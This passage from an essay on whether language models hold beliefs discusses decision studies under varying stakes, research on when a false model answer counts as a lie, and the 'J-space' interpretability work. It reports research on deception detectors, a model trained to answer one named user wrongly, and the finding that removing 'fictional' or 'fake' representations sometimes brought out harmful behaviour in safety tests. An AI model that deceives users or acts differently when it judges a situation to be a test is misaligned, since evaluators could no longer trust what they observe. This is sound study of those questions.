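If r is 4, the threshold is 20 per cent, the same as for a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A model that puts the probability of disease at 25 per cent should accept this bet, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should refuse the bet if a win brings only 2 points, because the expected loss is then 0.25 points.

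Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could explain all 16 answers to a case. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

logit(probability of answering yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where z is the degree of belief, logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. It was important to keep this rule simple. If each question could have its own complicated rule, a single number could encode any set of answers, just as a flexible enough alignment map can make any account fit a network.

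For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. They also worked well for areas and types of decision that the researchers had left out when estimating the rule. In the best models, predictions based on a single stated probability were more than 90 per cent as successful as those based on all the other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often depended on the wording. For instance, they tended to say yes only at a higher probability when the question described the decision as a bet.

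These results answer part of Friedman and Duede's objection. When the stakes changed, the strongest models changed their decisions roughly as they should, and a single degree of belief still explained those decisions. We would expect this of a belief more than of an acceptance. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept the results and still deny that the models believe anything. The sceptic might say that z describes what a competent adviser would think, and that the model is good at writing an adviser's answers. Someone who agrees with Dennett would reply that if we can predict a system this well by ascribing a belief to it, it has that belief. That reply leaves open whether the belief is the network's or the adviser's.

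Smolin and Wilder also compared the network with individual conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, start reasoning about the same case five times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each start. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on the reasoning that came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after a different one, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decisions.

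Conversations with the same network therefore tend to share beliefs but can come to differ. This doesn't settle whether the network or the conversations have the beliefs. The conversations may be like two doctors from the same medical school who disagree about a patient after thinking about the case. We wouldn't attribute either opinion to the school, so on this comparison the conversations have the beliefs. Someone who thinks the network has them could instead compare it to a single doctor who might have reached a different conclusion if she had started from a different symptom.

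### When is a false answer a lie?

To test whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples in which they know that a model is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues argue that this requires knowing not only the truth but also what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which are often unclear.

It is hard to tell strategic deception from a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps only because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. If the dog keeps whining in the same way after seeing that its owner is sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of misleading her.

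Role-play causes another difficulty. The honesty test counts Gemini's answer to the President as dishonest, but Gemini also described the guard snapping to attention and keeping a calm face despite the adrenaline, as if it were writing a story. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use, the newer and larger models mostly answered that the prompts were implausible. When the researchers told Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

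A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this claim. Gemini gave up the role more readily when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so that it was mistaken and not lying. This is plausible for that conversation, but the network could still produce the right answer in others. Researchers who take a model's answer in one conversation as evidence of what it believes in another assume that the belief belongs to the network.

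We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably thinks there is food there. We may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. In an ordinary conversation, its statements are also its only actions, so we can't compare what it says with anything else it does.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, the example is clear, but a detector tested only on such examples may only recognise written plans. Developers can train a model on documents that state something false, but they then have to check whether the model has come to believe it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that use tools, because these can act in ways that conflict with what they say. They allow that a detector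 trained on simple lies could still work on strategic ones, but point out that nobody could confirm this without some clear cases of strategic deception. Smolin and Wilder's method would not provide such cases by itself, because a model that kept up a lie might make all 16 answers agree with it.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to find out which of a model's internal states it could report, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activations at one point in a text would affect the final layer's activations at that point and later ones. They then averaged the results over a thousand texts:

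J = average of ∂h(final layer)/∂h(earlier layer),

where h stands for the activations. The network turns its final activations directly into scores for possible next words, so J makes it possible to translate earlier activations into a ranked list of words that they tend to make the model say, now or later. The average is important because a pattern that leads to the word "orange" in just one text may have some other role that is peculiar to that text.

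This gives one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that combine a few of these directions.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby. To test whether the J-space had a special role, they divided Claude's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the intended word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5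 per cent, and this effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the relevant word directions from changing.

The lens also revealed words that Claude was not about to say. The researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the sentence.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a passage in Spanish. Claude then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked only to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Something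 outside the J-space must still have carried the information that the text was in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as approximate and incomplete. It can miss concepts that take more than one word or word-piece to express, although they describe extensions that capture some of these. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words, so it is not surprising that changing the directions changes what Claude reports. The effects on mental arithmetic and on answers about currencies are better evidence that the directions do more than prepare Claude to say particular words.

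### Does availability for report mark an agent-level state?

Dennett proposed in 1978 that a person is conscious of whatever is available for her to report. If the same idea applied to language models, the J-space would show what Claude itself has access to, rather than what only its parts use. But McDowell's frog notices specks and can't report them, so an agent-level state need not be available for report.

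The Spanish experiment suggests a better criterion. Information outside the J-space affected which words came next, while information inside it affected answers to several kinds of question. Evans drew a similar contrast between a rat that only avoids a food and a person who can use the belief that it is poisonous for many purposes. Dehaene and colleagues describe a test that also fits this contrast. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was asked to name either the country or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked for the country, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different one. It evidently needed this representation to control its answer, though not to produce the obvious one.

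McDowell could accept that all this explains what enables a model to report and reason, but deny that it explains what it is to believe something. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache would disagree. They helped develop the theory that the brain has a global workspace, a system that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. On their view, being conscious of something is simply having information about it enter this workspace. They think the J-space resembles a workspace in many ways, but note that Claude lacks the brain's recurrent loops and has no lasting memory of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

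A word in the J-space can be useful without being a belief. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a topic, words for it appeared more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they told Claude to think about it. Finding "orange" in the J-space therefore doesn't show whether Claude believes something about oranges, wants one or is trying not to think about them. Chalmers's log would have to record which of these is true, which a list of words can't do.

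The J-space may still help with role-play. When Claude played a character other than itself, the lens sometimes showed the word "fictional", so one conversation can contain both a character's lines and an assessment of them. Researchers could look for such words before a model answers the President, without prompting the thought by asking whether the scene is real. They would then need to test whether the assessment affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test in safety evaluations, and found that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown.

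Even with a positive result, the assessment that the guard is fictional could belong either to the conversation as a whole or to the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to portray. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training gives the J-space the Assistant's point of view. After it, words for the Assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appear there while the model is still reading the user's message. Those who think that only the conversation has beliefs can say that the training changed how the conversation responds. But the Assistant, unlike the guard, has a lasting effect on how the network works, which others can cite as evidence that it is more than a role and has beliefs of its own.
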